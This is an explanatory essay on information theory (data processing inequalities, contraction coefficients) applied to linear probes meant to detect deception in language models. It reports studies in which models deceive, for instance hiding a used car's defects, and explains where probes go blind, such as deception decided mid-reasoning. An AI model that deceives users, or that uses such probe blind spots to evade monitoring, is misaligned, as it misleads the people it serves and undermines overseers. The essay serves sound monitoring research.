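# Does information loss across layers limit what probes can recover about a model's intentions?

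## The question, and the terms needed to ask it

A large language model computes its output in a series of steps called layers. A probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers passed between layers and predicts something about the model, such as whether the answer it is producing is deceptive. Developers hope to use probes as monitors because a probe does not rely on the model's own account of what it is doing. A theorem from information theory, the mathematics of signals, shows that processing a signal can never add information about its source and may remove some. Stronger versions bound how fast a signal fades along a chain of noisy steps. If a sign of deceptive intent is present early in a model's computation, these theorems might limit what a probe near the end can recover.

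### Layers, hidden states and probes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers; Meta's Llama-3.3-70B has 80. Each layer outputs one vector for every token position, called the hidden state at that position. The model uses the final layer's hidden state at the last position to compute a score for every possible next token. It then picks one partly at random, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

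A layer has two parts. Attention carries information from one position to another, and a feed-forward network then works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there:

hidden state after layer k = hidden state after layer k − 1 + output of layer k

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel between layers, in which information persists unless a later layer deletes it.

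In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. To build a probe, researchers run the model on labeled examples, record the hidden state at a chosen layer, and fit a classifier to predict the label from that state, leaving the model unchanged. For a yes-or-no label, a linear probe computes a score, w · h + b, where h is the hidden state and fitting adjusts the weights w and the constant b. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, uses this formula with a fixed rescaling of h. It fits a separate probe at each of six depths, from 30 to 90 percent of the way through the model (layers 24 to 72 in an 80-layer model).

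The usual measure of a probe's quality is the AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Chance gives an AUROC of 0.5, while a deception probe with an AUROC of 0.9 ranks a deceptive answer above an honest one in nine pairs out of ten.

### Entropy and mutual information

Let S be the signal that the probe is meant to recover. The entropy of S measures, in bits, how uncertain S is before anyone looks at the model:

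H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

If a fair coin decides whether a model receives an instruction to be honest or to deceive, S has an entropy of exactly one bit. The mutual information between S and some reading X is the amount by which knowing X reduces that uncertainty:

I(S; X) = H(S) − H(S | X)

A reading that always reveals the result of a fair coin flip carries one bit about it, and an unrelated reading carries none. A reading that gives the wrong side 11 percent of the time leaves half a bit of uncertainty, so it carries only half a bit. No reading can carry more than one bit about a yes-or-no signal, which Alain and Bengio illustrate with a photograph that either does or does not contain a lion. A hidden state of several thousand numbers has ample room for one bit, so any limit on probes of late layers has to come from what the layers do to the signal.

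### The data processing inequality and its proof

Suppose that X carries information about S, and that a further step produces Y from X alone, with or without added noise. Then S → X → Y is a Markov chain, which means that for anyone who already knows X, Y holds nothing further about S. The data processing inequality (DPI) states that in such a chain

I(S; Y) ≤ I(S; X)

The proof rests on the chain rule, which splits the information that X and Y jointly carry about S into the share of one variable and whatever the other adds to it. The split works in either order:

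I(S; X, Y) = I(S; X) + I(S; Y | X)

I(S; X, Y) = I(S; Y) + I(S; X | Y)

Because Y comes from X alone, the term I(S; Y | X) is zero. Equating the two lines then gives

I(S; X) = I(S; Y) + I(S; X | Y)

Mutual information is never negative, so the left side is at least as large as I(S; Y), which completes the proof.

The leftover term, I(S; X | Y), is the exact size of the loss, which is the information X provides about S beyond what Y already provides. It is zero whenever the step from X to Y is injective, meaning that it never sends two different inputs to the same output, because Y then determines X. *Conditional probing* (2021) notes the same condition for representations of sentences. Without injectivity, the representation may be strictly less informative than the sentence. The DPI therefore allows loss but doesn't show that any occurs. Alain and Bengio write that every layer has less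 information than its parent layer, but the inequality implies only that it has no more.

A probe is itself a processing step, so the DPI applies to it too. A probe, however complex, cannot extract more information about S than the hidden states it reads contain.

### How eighty small losses could add up

The DPI holds even when every step in a chain is lossless, so it alone gives no reason to distrust probes on late layers. The worry comes from stronger versions of the inequality for noisy steps, which Polyanskiy and Wu (2015) survey in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*. Each noisy step has a contraction coefficient, the largest fraction of the information about any signal that can survive that step. Multiplying the coefficients along a chain gives an upper limit on the fraction that survives the whole chain.

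Suppose every layer of an 80-layer model has a coefficient of 0.95. If the input carries a one-bit signal, at most 0.95⁸⁰ of a bit, or about 0.017 bits, remains at the last layer. Fano's inequality, which converts information into error rates, then limits any probe at that layer to about 58 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With a coefficient of 0.90, the limit falls below 51 percent. On these assumptions, a clear early sign of deceptive intent would be almost gone by the last layer, and a better probe could not recover it there.

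Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, had a model play both sides of 28 research-planning dialogues between personas ranging from high-school student to professor. The personas never stated their credentials, so a speaker's expertise showed only in how that speaker engaged. Linear probes at every fourth layer of Llama-3.3-70B classified the conversation partner's expertise into four levels. Accuracy peaked at 0.79 at layer 8 and fell to near chance (0.25) by layer 40.

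The same experiment also contains evidence against a fixed loss per layer. Probe accuracy for the speaker's own level, which the setup stated explicitly, stayed above 0.60 at every layer. That accuracy on a four-way label requires about 0.4 bits of information, roughly ten times what a contraction coefficient of 0.95 per layer would leave at layer 76. Because the coefficient limits every signal, one signal that survives nearly intact rules out a low coefficient. The measurement is rough, with one model and 56 instances for each probe, but it suggests that whatever happened to the partner's expertise was specific to that signal.

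### The chain runs over all token positions

The DPI requires each stage to depend only on the stage before it. A single token position does not meet this condition, because attention brings in information from other positions. For example, a prompt might tell the model to lie and later contain the word "whale". Before the first layer, the vector for "whale" is the same whatever the instruction was, so it carries zero bits about the instruction. One attention step can copy the instruction into that position, so that the vector carries a full bit. This is consistent with the DPI, because the bit was already in the model at the position of another word.

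The chain that the DPI does cover runs over whole layers. Write X₀ for the token vectors of all positions together, and Xₖ for all the hidden states after layer k. Each Xₖ depends only on Xₖ₋₁, so for a signal contained in the text

I(S; X₀) ≥ I(S; X₁) ≥ … ≥ I(S; X₈₀)

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) worked this out for BERT, an earlier transformer from Google. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information. For example, "love" is the subject of "love is blind" and the object in "greed can blind love". The word alone does not determine its role, but a hidden state that also encodes the rest of the sentence can. They assume that BERT never produces the same vector for two different words-in-context. They call this assumption mild because, ignoring numerical rounding, there are uncountably many vectors but only countably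 many sentences. Under this assumption, each sentence corresponds to exactly one sequence of vectors, which holds the same information about any linguistic property as the sentence does.

A probe on one position can thus improve with depth without contradicting the DPI. It can also get worse even if the layer as a whole loses no information. Okamoto and Sarti read only the position just before the model's next turn, so the drop in their probe's performance by layer 40 doesn't show whether other positions still held information about the partner's expertise. In models that generate text from left to right, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so a late-layer hidden state at position 50 can depend only on the early-layer hidden states at positions 1 to 50.

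### Three things "intention" can mean

Mutual information also requires S to be a definite random variable, and "the model's intention" could refer to several.

The prompt may determine S. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) uses a typical recipe for training deception probes on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. One prompt instructs the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other instructs it to pretend to be a deceptive person. The same statement about the blue whale follows both. If a coin flip determines the prompt, S is a function of the text, and the token vectors jointly carry the full bit. The chain of inequalities then applies as written, so the information can stay level or fall by an amount that depends on the layers.

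The case is different when training has put the intention into the weights. Within one model the weights are fixed, so S has a single value and zero entropy, and the layers have no information about S to lose. S varies only across models, as when a model is chosen by coin flip from a base model and a finetuned copy (one that has had further training on a narrower set of examples). But S then affects every layer directly. Someone who knows all the hidden states after layer k − 1 still cannot work out those after layer k without knowing which model is running. The proof of the DPI requires I(S; Xₖ | Xₖ₋₁) to be zero, and here it is not, so information about S can grow with depth. Nottingham, a blogger who disclaims any training in the field, makes the general point that the choice of processing function adds information, since somebody first had to learn that function from data.

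*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows the effect in practice. It examines 33 finetuned models, some with implanted false facts and others trained on bad medical or financial advice. The paper compares each model with its unfinetuned counterpart by running both on 10,000 samples of unrelated text and averaging the difference between their hidden states at the middle layer, over the first five tokens only. Both models read the same text, so the difference came from the weights. An AI agent with access to these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the finetuning as agents that could only chat with the models. It is doubtful how far this carries over to a deceptive aim acquired in ordinary training. The paper suggests that the traces come from overfitting to narrow data, and mixing general text into the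 finetuning data mostly removed them.

Finally, an intention may be a choice that does not exist until the model samples a token. The token history fully determines a model's internal state, so randomness enters only when a token is sampled (Shkolnikov, 2026, *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*). Shkolnikov told two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". Every run that reached this point had the same transcript, and so the same hidden states. When asked afterwards what they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across the ten options. The earlier hidden states therefore contained no information about which answer a given run would produce. When Shkolnikov had the model sample a choice and then placed it in the history, the model's later preference followed that choice in about 99 percent of cases.

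Deception can arise in the same way. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) put four reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, in five situations where deception gives them an advantage, such as selling a used car with hidden defects. They never instructed the models to deceive. Repeated runs from one starting state produced both honest and deceptive outcomes, and the researchers paired one of each. Both runs in a pair have identical hidden states at the end of the prompt, so every probe applied there, at any layer, has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on these pairs.

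To find where the outcome was settled, Merrill and Srivastava cut each chain of thought after successive sentences, sampled 50 continuations from each cut, and counted how many ended in deception. In 16 to 58 percent of the deceptive runs, depending on the model, a single sentence raised the rate of deception by more than 30 percentage points. The first such sentence came on average 57 to 67 percent of the way through the reasoning. A probe that reads only the prompt's hidden states cannot detect a choice made during the reasoning, however well the layers preserve information. It can at most estimate how likely deception is. That estimate is useful when some prompts are more likely to lead to deception than others. If half of the prompts lead to deception 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent of the time, the hidden states at the end of the prompt can carry up to 0.53 bits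 about the outcome.

### Signals that take shape in the middle layers

An early sign of an intention can fade with depth only if a probe could read it early on. When an intention follows from the prompt, the information is in the token vectors from the start, but it may be in a form that no simple probe can use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with two versions of one lion photograph, a page of raw hexadecimal code and the picture itself. The code contains at least as much information, but a person could recognize the lion in time to react only from the picture. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, their linear probes misclassified 99 percent of images when reading the input and 31 percent at the last block of layers, with error falling almost without interruption in between. The layers cannot have added information about the image's class, so the error fell because more of that information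 became usable, meaning that a given kind of classifier could extract it.

Deceptive intent may follow a similar course. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) places a probe for intent at the last token of the prompt, before the model has generated anything, and describes intent as crystallizing in the middle layers. At layers 16 to 21, the probe flagged a deceptive version of Mistral 7B in 96 percent of cases and the base model in 33 percent. The two versions have different weights, so part of that gap may come from information that the weights added as the layers processed the prompt, as happens with any trained-in objective.

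A signal that becomes readable only at layer 40 is computed from information that passed through the earlier layers, and a high loss at each of them would have destroyed that information. For intentions that the prompt fixes, the data processing inequality (DPI) therefore also means that a successful probe sets a minimum on the information in earlier layers. If a probe at layer 40 identifies a balanced yes-or-no signal with 90 percent accuracy, that layer holds at least 0.53 bits about the signal. The hidden states of every earlier layer, taken over all positions, also held at least 0.53 bits, even where a probe on those layers found nothing.

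## Theorems on how information fades through noisy steps

The 80-layer example above assumed a contraction coefficient of 0.95 per layer. When a step's randomness is fully known, its coefficient can be calculated from the step's probabilities. Coefficients combine by known rules, with very different results for a single chain of steps and for a network that carries many copies of a signal.

### Contraction coefficients for distances and for information

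Information theorists call a noisy step a channel, meaning a rule that gives the probability of every output y for each input x. Suppose the inputs follow a distribution P when a model is deceptive and a distribution Q when it is honest. The channel turns P and Q into output distributions P′ and Q′, which are usually harder to tell apart. Contraction coefficients apply to the difference between two distributions as well as to information, and give the largest fraction of either that can remain after the channel.

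One measure of the difference is the total variation distance:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The total variation distance (TV) between P and Q is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. The best accuracy any classifier can reach on a balanced yes-or-no signal is (1 + TV)/2.

Another measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average evidence, in bits, that an observation drawn from P gives for P over Q:

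D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

Each measure has its own coefficient, the largest ratio over all pairs of input distributions:

η_TV = max TV(P′, Q′) / TV(P, Q)

η_KL = max D(P′‖Q′) / D(P‖Q)

Roland Dobrushin studied η_TV, now called the Dobrushin coefficient, in 1956. He showed that it can be found by comparing pairs of single inputs instead of all pairs of input distributions. It equals the largest total variation distance between the channel's output distributions for any two inputs.

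Rudolf Ahlswede and Péter Gács studied the contraction of KL divergence in 1976. Calmon, Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong Data Processing Inequalities for Input Constrained Additive Noise Channels*, credit them with what appear to be the first strong data processing inequalities (SDPIs) for mutual information. For any signal S that reaches Y only through X, the inequality is

I(S; Y) ≤ η_KL · I(S; X)

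The mutual information I(S; X) is the average, over values of S, of the KL divergence between the distribution of X given that value and the overall distribution of X. If the channel shrinks every KL divergence to at most a fraction η_KL of its original value, it shrinks their average to at most the same fraction. No smaller constant works for all signals, so mutual information and KL divergence have the same coefficient.

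According to Polyanskiy and Wu's survey, η_KL is never larger than η_TV and is usually smaller, and if either equals 1, so does the other. Ordentlich and Polyanskiy (2020) proved in *Strong Data Processing Constant is Achieved by Binary Inputs* that η_KL for a channel with many possible inputs can be found by considering only two inputs at a time.

Vandenbroucque, Esposito and Gastpar (2026) show in *Contraction of Rényi Divergences for Discrete Channels* that, for channels with finitely many inputs and outputs, the coefficient is 1 exactly when some pair of inputs has no possible output in common. This is because an observer can then always tell those two inputs apart. A step with no randomness meets this condition unless it sends every input to the same output.

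A step's coefficient describes the signal that the step preserves best, so a high coefficient does not guarantee that a particular signal survives. For example, a step that receives two bits, copies the first and replaces the second with a coin flip has a coefficient of 1, even though nothing about the second bit survives.

### A bit passed along a chain

Applying the SDPI at each of n noisy steps in a row gives the product rule used above:

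I(S; Yₙ) ≤ η₁ · η₂ · … · ηₙ · I(S; X₁)

where X₁ is the input to the first step. The bound still holds if some device processes the signal between steps, since by the data processing inequality such processing cannot add information about S.

The standard example is the binary symmetric channel, which transmits one bit and flips it with probability δ. Its coefficients are

η_KL = (1 − 2δ)² and η_TV = |1 − 2δ|

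With a flip probability of 0.01, η_KL is 0.98², or 0.9604, so at most 0.9604⁸⁰ of a bit, or about 0.04 bits, survives 80 steps. The exact amount for a fair input bit is 0.029 bits, because 80 such channels in a row act as one channel with a flip probability of (1 − 0.98⁸⁰)/2, or about 0.401.

| Steps | Upper bound (bits) | Exact value (bits) | Best accuracy in guessing the bit |
|---|---|---|---|
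| 1 | 0.960 | 0.919 | 99.0% |
| 10 | 0.668 | 0.559 | 90.9% |
| 40 | 0.199 | 0.148 | 72.3% |
| 80 | 0.039 | 0.029 | 59.9% |

The bound is too high because a strong signal loses a larger share of its information than a faint one. A full bit loses 8 percent at the first step. As the signal weakens, the loss per step approaches 4 percent, the loss the coefficient describes. Calmon and colleagues give a formula for the most information that can leave this channel for any amount that enters, and the fraction that survives is always highest for the faintest signals.

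An upper bound of this kind can prove that a signal has faded but not that it has survived. In this example the bound is close to the true value, and an error rate of only 1 percent per step removes nearly all the information over 80 steps.

### How redundancy protects a signal

The chain above carries a single bit with no backup. Now suppose that a system sends n copies of the bit through separate channels, each with independent noise. The coefficient of all n channels together is at most

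1 − (1 − η)ⁿ

where η is the coefficient of one channel. Polyanskiy and Wu prove this bound and show that it holds even if the sender sees each output before choosing the next input.

The formula can be explained by comparison with an erasure channel, which delivers its input intact with probability η and otherwise delivers a blank. This channel preserves exactly a fraction η of the information about any signal. Polyanskiy and Wu show that a channel has a coefficient of at most η if and only if this erasure channel would reveal at least as much about every signal. Replacing each noisy copy with an erasure channel therefore gives an upper bound. At least one of the n copies gets through with probability 1 − (1 − η)ⁿ.

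A channel with a flip probability of 0.4 is very noisy. Its coefficient is 0.2², or 0.04, and one copy of a fair bit carries 0.029 bits after passing through it. For 100 copies, the bound on the coefficient is 1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰, or 0.983. For 1,000 copies, the bound differs from 1 by about 2 parts in 10¹⁸, so it places almost no limit on how much information can survive.

The actual amount of surviving information is also high. With 100 copies, the outputs together carry about 0.92 bits, and a majority vote recovers the original bit 97.8 percent of the time. The same calculation applies to 100 of the 80-step chains running side by side, because each ends with a flip probability of almost exactly 0.4. Each chain ends with 0.029 bits, but together they hold about 0.9 bits.

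A system needs far fewer copies if it repairs errors along the way. Suppose a system keeps three copies of the bit, each with a flip probability of 0.01 per step. After every step, it takes a majority vote and resets all three copies to the result. The vote introduces an error only if at least two copies flip in the same step, which happens in about 3 of every 10,000 steps. After 80 steps, the system still has 0.84 bits of information about the original value, compared with 0.029 for a single unprotected copy. This assumes the voting itself makes no errors.

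How well a signal survives noise depends on how it is stored, and having many components does not by itself protect it. Suppose that S is the parity of 100 bits (whether the number of ones is odd or even), and that the bits are otherwise random. Any 99 of them then hold no information about S. Polyanskiy and Wu use the erasure comparison to derive an inequality due to Alex Samorodnitsky, which limits the surviving information to the average amount in a random subset of the bits, where each bit is included with probability η. Only the complete set holds information about the parity, so with a flip probability of 0.01, which makes η 0.9604, at most 0.9604¹⁰⁰, or 0.018 bits, survives. If all 100 bits were copies of S, the loss would be negligible.

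### Networks with many paths

In many systems, noisy components branch and recombine, so a signal can reach the output by several overlapping routes. Evans and Schulman (1999), in *Signal propagation and noisy circuits*, studied this in John von Neumann's model of noisy computation, where every component of a circuit fails independently with a fixed probability. Von Neumann had shown how to build reliable circuits from such components, though these circuits are deeper than noiseless ones by a constant factor. Evans and Schulman found a lower limit on that factor and an upper limit on the noise at which reliable computation is possible.

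Polyanskiy and Wu extract from this work a general method for finding the coefficient of a whole network from the coefficients of its parts. It begins with the nodes an observer reads and works backwards. Let V be a set of nodes, and let W be a further node that comes after them and has coefficient η_W. Then

η(V and W) ≤ η_W · η(V and the inputs of W) + (1 − η_W) · η(V)

where η(V) is the coefficient of the channel from the source to V. The right side is what an observer would get if W revealed all of its inputs with probability η_W and nothing otherwise, as in the erasure comparison. Repeating the step removes one node at a time until only the source remains.

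If each node is kept independently with probability equal to its coefficient, the coefficient of the whole network is at most the probability that an unbroken path remains from the source to the nodes being read. In a single chain, every node has to survive, so the bound is the product of the coefficients. With n parallel copies, each with coefficient η, one surviving node is enough, so the bound is 1 − (1 − η)ⁿ.

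Evans and Schulman's original estimate is looser but easier to compute. It multiplies the coefficients along each path from the source and adds up the products. For two parallel channels this gives 2η, while the deletion argument gives 2η − η².

The sum over paths makes it clear how fast branching can offset noise. Suppose that every node in a layered network reads k nodes from the layer before, and that each node has coefficient η. A node in layer L then lies at the end of at most kᴸ paths, each of which contributes ηᴸ. The bound on what this node can preserve is therefore

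(kη)ᴸ

With a flip probability of 0.2 at each node, η is 0.36. If every node has two inputs, kη is 0.72, and the bound after 80 layers is about 4 × 10⁻¹². Even for 1,000 nodes read together, the sum is only about 4 × 10⁻⁹, so the signal has certainly faded. If every node has three inputs, kη is 1.08 and the sum over paths exceeds 1, so it gives no useful limit. The deletion argument still gives a bound for a single node, but that bound levels off at about 0.08 as depth increases.

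The signal can fade away even when the bound stays above zero. Suppose each node in the three-input network takes a majority vote of independent inputs and then flips the result with probability 0.2. When the inputs lean slightly toward the correct answer, the vote strengthens that lean by a factor of 1.5, but the noise multiplies it by 0.6. The net factor is 0.9 per layer, so the signal fades. For this design, the bound from the deletion argument is much higher than the amount of information that actually gets through.

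### Continuous signals with limited power

So far the signals have been bits. A continuous signal can take any numerical value, and the usual model of noise adds a random Gaussian amount at each step:

Y = X + Z

where Z has mean 0 and variance 1. How much survives depends on how large X may be compared with the noise. If |X| can never exceed a peak value A, the two inputs that are easiest to tell apart are A and −A. The Dobrushin coefficient is then the probability that |Z| is at most A. For A = 1 this is 0.683. Over 80 steps, the total variation distance between two messages falls to at most 0.683⁸⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴.

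The result changes if the limit applies only to the average power, E[X²], as Polyanskiy and Wu (2015) showed in *Dissipation of information in channels with input constraints*. Suppose a sender transmits 0 almost all the time and, with a small probability t, sends a pulse, which is +a for one message and −a for the other. The total variation distance between the two messages is t before the noise and t times the probability that |Z| is at most a afterwards. The sender can make the pulses larger but rarer, keeping the average power ta² constant. That probability, which is the fraction of the distance that survives, then approaches 1, so the coefficient of the channel is 1 under any limit on average power.

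Multiplying coefficients of 1 gives no bound at all. Yet the distance does shrink at every step, because the fraction only comes close to 1 when t is very small. In other words, only differences that are already faint pass through almost intact. A single number cannot describe this, so Polyanskiy and Wu use a function that they call the Dobrushin curve. For each distance t, it gives the largest distance that can remain after the channel:

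F(t) = max TV(P′, Q′) over all pairs with TV(P, Q) ≤ t that respect the power limit

With no power limit, the curve is a straight line whose slope is the Dobrushin coefficient. For the Gaussian channel with average power E, they find that

F(t) = t · Pr(|Z| ≤ √(E/t))

The following values are for E = 1, where the signal has the same average power as the noise.

| Distance before the step | Largest distance after it | Minimum share lost |
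|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.683 | 32% |
| 0.25 | 0.239 | 4.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.0998 | 0.16% |
| 0.04 | just under 0.04 | 0.00006% |

Applying F repeatedly gives a bound for a chain of steps. Starting from a distance of 1, the bound is 0.24 after 10 steps, 0.12 after 80 and 0.07 after 1,000. At a distance of 0.12, a classifier can reach at most 56 percent accuracy on a balanced yes-or-no signal. That is poor, but far better than the peak limit allows after 80 steps.

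For a chain of n steps, Polyanskiy and Wu prove that the total variation distance between the joint distribution of message and output and what it would be if the two were independent is at most a constant divided by log n. The mutual information is at most a constant times

log log n / log n

Both limits go to zero, so the message eventually disappears, but very slowly. Squaring the length of the chain, for example from 80 steps to 6,400, only halves 1/log n. In a chain of binary symmetric channels, by contrast, information falls exponentially with length.

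Polyanskiy and Wu derived the limit on information indirectly, by first bounding total variation. KL divergence has no useful counterpart to the Dobrushin curve here, because with limited average power some pairs of distributions keep practically all of their KL divergence. Calmon and colleagues later bounded the mutual information after a step directly, as a function of the mutual information before it, and showed that it is always strictly lower after the step. For a faint signal carrying information t, the guaranteed loss is roughly e^(−(E/t) log(1/t)), which becomes tiny as t shrinks. Applying their bound repeatedly gives the same rate, log log n / log n.

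They also show that added noise must cause a loss unless some shift of the noise is perfectly distinguishable from the noise itself. Noise Z that is uniform between 0 and 1 is an exception. If the input X is either 0 or 1, the sum X + Z is below 1 when X is 0 and above 1 when X is 1, so the receiver recovers the bit without error. Gaussian noise must cause a loss, because every output is possible for every input.

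### The slow rate depends on the relays

In Polyanskiy and Wu's chain, a relay between two noisy steps turns the output of one into the input of the next. The rate of log log n / log n is an upper bound for all relays, and only relays designed to preserve the signal attain it. Polyanskiy and Wu construct such relays for a message W that is a Gaussian random number. The first relay sends a pulse if W is above a high threshold and otherwise sends 0. Every later relay sends a fresh pulse if its input is above half the pulse height and otherwise sends 0. The pulse height is 4√(log n), and the threshold makes pulses rare enough to stay within the power limit.

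For a chain of 80 steps, the pulse height is 8.4, and the first relay sends a pulse only when W is in the top 1.4 percent of its possible values. The chance that noise causes an error anywhere along the chain is about 0.1 percent. The final output therefore shows almost without error whether W was in that top 1.4 percent, but nothing else about W. This is about 0.1 bits of information.

Relays that merely rescale their input do much worse. If W is Gaussian, every signal in the chain is then Gaussian too, and the squared correlation between the message and the final output falls at least as fast as

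(E / (1 + E))ⁿ

With E = 1, this is 2⁻⁸⁰ after 80 steps, or about 10⁻²⁴. The loss is exponential even though the channel's coefficient is 1, because that coefficient covers all input distributions, including those with rare, large pulses. For a Gaussian input of power E, the coefficient is only E/(1 + E). *The Strong Data Processing Inequality Under the Heat Flow* (Klartag and Ordentlich, 2025) proves upper and lower bounds on such coefficients for other fixed input distributions.

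The rate of decay also depends on the type of power limit. If the constraint applies to a higher moment, E[|X|ᵖ] with p greater than 2, large pulses must be rarer, and the distance falls at least as fast as (log n)^(−p/2). The more tightly the constraint restricts large values, the closer the decay comes to the exponential rate under a peak limit.

The bound weakens as the number of dimensions grows. If each step transmits a vector of d numbers, with independent noise and a fixed average power for each number, the relays can use an error-correcting code to spread the message over all d of them. Polyanskiy and Wu show that, in this setting, d must grow at least in proportion to log n to send information reliably over n steps at a fixed rate per dimension. Calmon and colleagues find that, in the limit of infinitely many dimensions, no strong data processing inequality holds for mutual information.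 The only remaining limits are the ordinary data processing inequality and the capacity of the channel, which is the most information it can carry in a single use.

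## Applying the theorems to the layers of a neural network

The bounds above all depend on randomness in the steps. A trained language model has almost none inside a layer, because the same hidden states give the same result each time. A deterministic step like this has a contraction coefficient of 1, no matter how much of its input the layer discards. The 80-layer example with a coefficient of 0.95 per layer therefore does not describe such a model.

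### Why a deterministic layer has a coefficient of 1

Let X be the input to a layer and g(X) its output, where g is a fixed function with at least two different output values. Finding the coefficient means finding the signal that the layer preserves best. Let S be any function of the layer's own output that varies between inputs, such as whether the first number in g(X) is positive. Anyone who knows X can compute g(X) and then S, and anyone who knows g(X) can compute S directly. This gives

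I(S; X) = H(S) = I(S; g(X))

The layer loses nothing about S, so its coefficient is 1, and so is the product for 80 such layers.

The result holds even for a layer that discards nearly all of its input. If a layer reads 4,096 numbers and outputs only the sign of the first, its coefficient is still 1, because S could be that sign. This is also true if we consider only realistic prompts, since the argument works for any input distribution under which the output varies.

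The same layer can completely erase a different signal. Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces every negative number with 0. Suppose a unit receives −1 when the prompt calls for deception and −3 when it calls for honesty. It outputs 0 in both cases, which loses a full bit about deception. If the two inputs were −1 and 2, the outputs would be 0 and 2, and the bit would survive. For any signal, the loss is I(S; X | g(X)), the leftover term in the proof of the DPI. A deterministic layer loses information about S only if it merges inputs that differ in what they indicate about S.

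*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) works out this condition for ReLU networks. Each pattern of active and inactive units corresponds to a region of the input space, and within a region the network is a linear map plus a constant. Knowing an input's region as well as a layer's output can reveal more about the input's class than the output alone. This happens exactly when inputs from different regions produce the same output and the mix of classes among those inputs depends on the region.

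Determinism also matters for probes that read several layers at once. *The Layer Mystery of VLA* (2026), a study of models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, assumes that every layer is deterministic. The hidden states of any set of layers are then a function of those at the earliest layer in the set, so together they hold exactly as much information about a target as the earliest layer alone. A probe on several layers can still be more accurate than a probe on one, but only because the later layers present the same information in a more usable form.

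### Randomness added during training

In *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, He, Yu and Goldfeld (2024) study how depth affects the gap between a network's performance on its training data and on new data. They want to use SDPIs to show that a bound on this gap shrinks from layer to layer, but they note that the coefficients become 1 if every layer is deterministic. They obtain smaller coefficients only for three techniques that add randomness during training.

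Dropout sets each of a layer's d units to 0 independently with probability δ. The coefficient is

η_KL = 1 − δᵈ

If two inputs differ in every unit and contain no zeros, a single surviving unit is enough to tell which was present, so the information disappears only if all d units drop out. With two units and δ = 0.5, the coefficient is 0.75, and at most 0.75⁸⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰, of the information could survive 80 layers. With 4,096 units and δ = 0.1, the coefficient differs from 1 by only 10⁻⁴⁰⁹⁶. But a signal that only one unit carries disappears with probability δ at each step, whatever the width of the layer. With δ = 0.1, about 0.02 percent of it would survive 80 steps.

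DropConnect removes individual weights instead of whole units. If it removes each weight with probability δ, the coefficient is at most

1 − δ^(d·d′)

where d and d′ are the widths of the layers that the weights connect. For wide layers, this bound is even closer to 1 than the coefficient for dropout.

The third technique adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation ε to every unit. The coefficient then depends on D, the largest possible distance between two outputs before the noise:

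η_TV ≤ 1 − 2Q(D / 2ε)

Here Q(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds x. He et al. replace D with √(2d) · M, where M is the largest absolute value of a unit's output. This value is large enough when outputs are never negative, but it is too small for tanh, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, because two output vectors can be almost 2√d apart. The bound for tanh should be 1 − 2Q(√d / ε).

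With this correction, getting the bound of 0.95 used in the 80-layer example requires a layer of only four tanh units and noise with a standard deviation of 1, which is as large as a unit's largest output. With 4,096 units and the same noise, the bound is within 10⁻⁸⁹⁰ of 1.

He and colleagues leave attention layers and residual connections to future work. They suggest that nonlinear SDPIs, which include the Dobrushin curve, might provide contraction curves for deterministic networks. But a curve that has to hold for every signal cannot improve on the DPI, because the signal could be a noisy copy of the layer's output. Such a copy can carry any amount of information up to the output's entropy, and a deterministic layer preserves all of it.

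### The claim that convolution and pooling contract information

Zhang, Liu and Tao (2018), in *An Information-Theoretic View for Deep Learning*, concluded that ordinary layers do have coefficients below 1. They call a layer that loses information a contraction layer, and say this happens whenever the rank of the layer's weight matrix is lower than the number of its inputs, because some changes to the input then don't affect the output. In image classifiers, they state, convolutional layers (which apply the same small filters all over an image) and pooling layers (which summarize neighboring values) are always contraction layers. As the number of contraction layers grows, their bound on the gap between training and test performance falls exponentially, and in the limit the output loses all predictive information.

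The argument applies the SDPI for noisy steps to every step whose input cannot be recovered from its output, but such a step need not be noisy. For example, a layer that receives two numbers and outputs only the first has rank 1, which is lower than its number of inputs, so it counts as a contraction layer. But the layer is deterministic and its output varies, so its SDPI coefficient is 1.

The inequality can hold for a particular signal that depends on what the layer discards. If S consists of two independent fair bits, one in each number, this layer preserves half of the information. Further layers need not cause further losses. In a stack of 80 layers that each set the second number to 0, only the first loses anything, because the others receive a number that is already 0. Random noise, by contrast, can destroy more information at every step. In a deterministic network, information about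 a signal would decay exponentially only if each layer discarded a further share of what remained of that same signal.

The signal in Zhang and colleagues' theorem is the set of weights in the final classifier. They consider how much information each layer's version of the training data carries about those weights. This information can fall with depth if the weights depend on details that the layers discard. But if the classifier is fitted like a probe, with the earlier layers frozen, its weights depend on the training data only through the last layer's features and the labels. Together, those features and labels contain all the information that the training data carries about the weights, so the information does not fall with depth.

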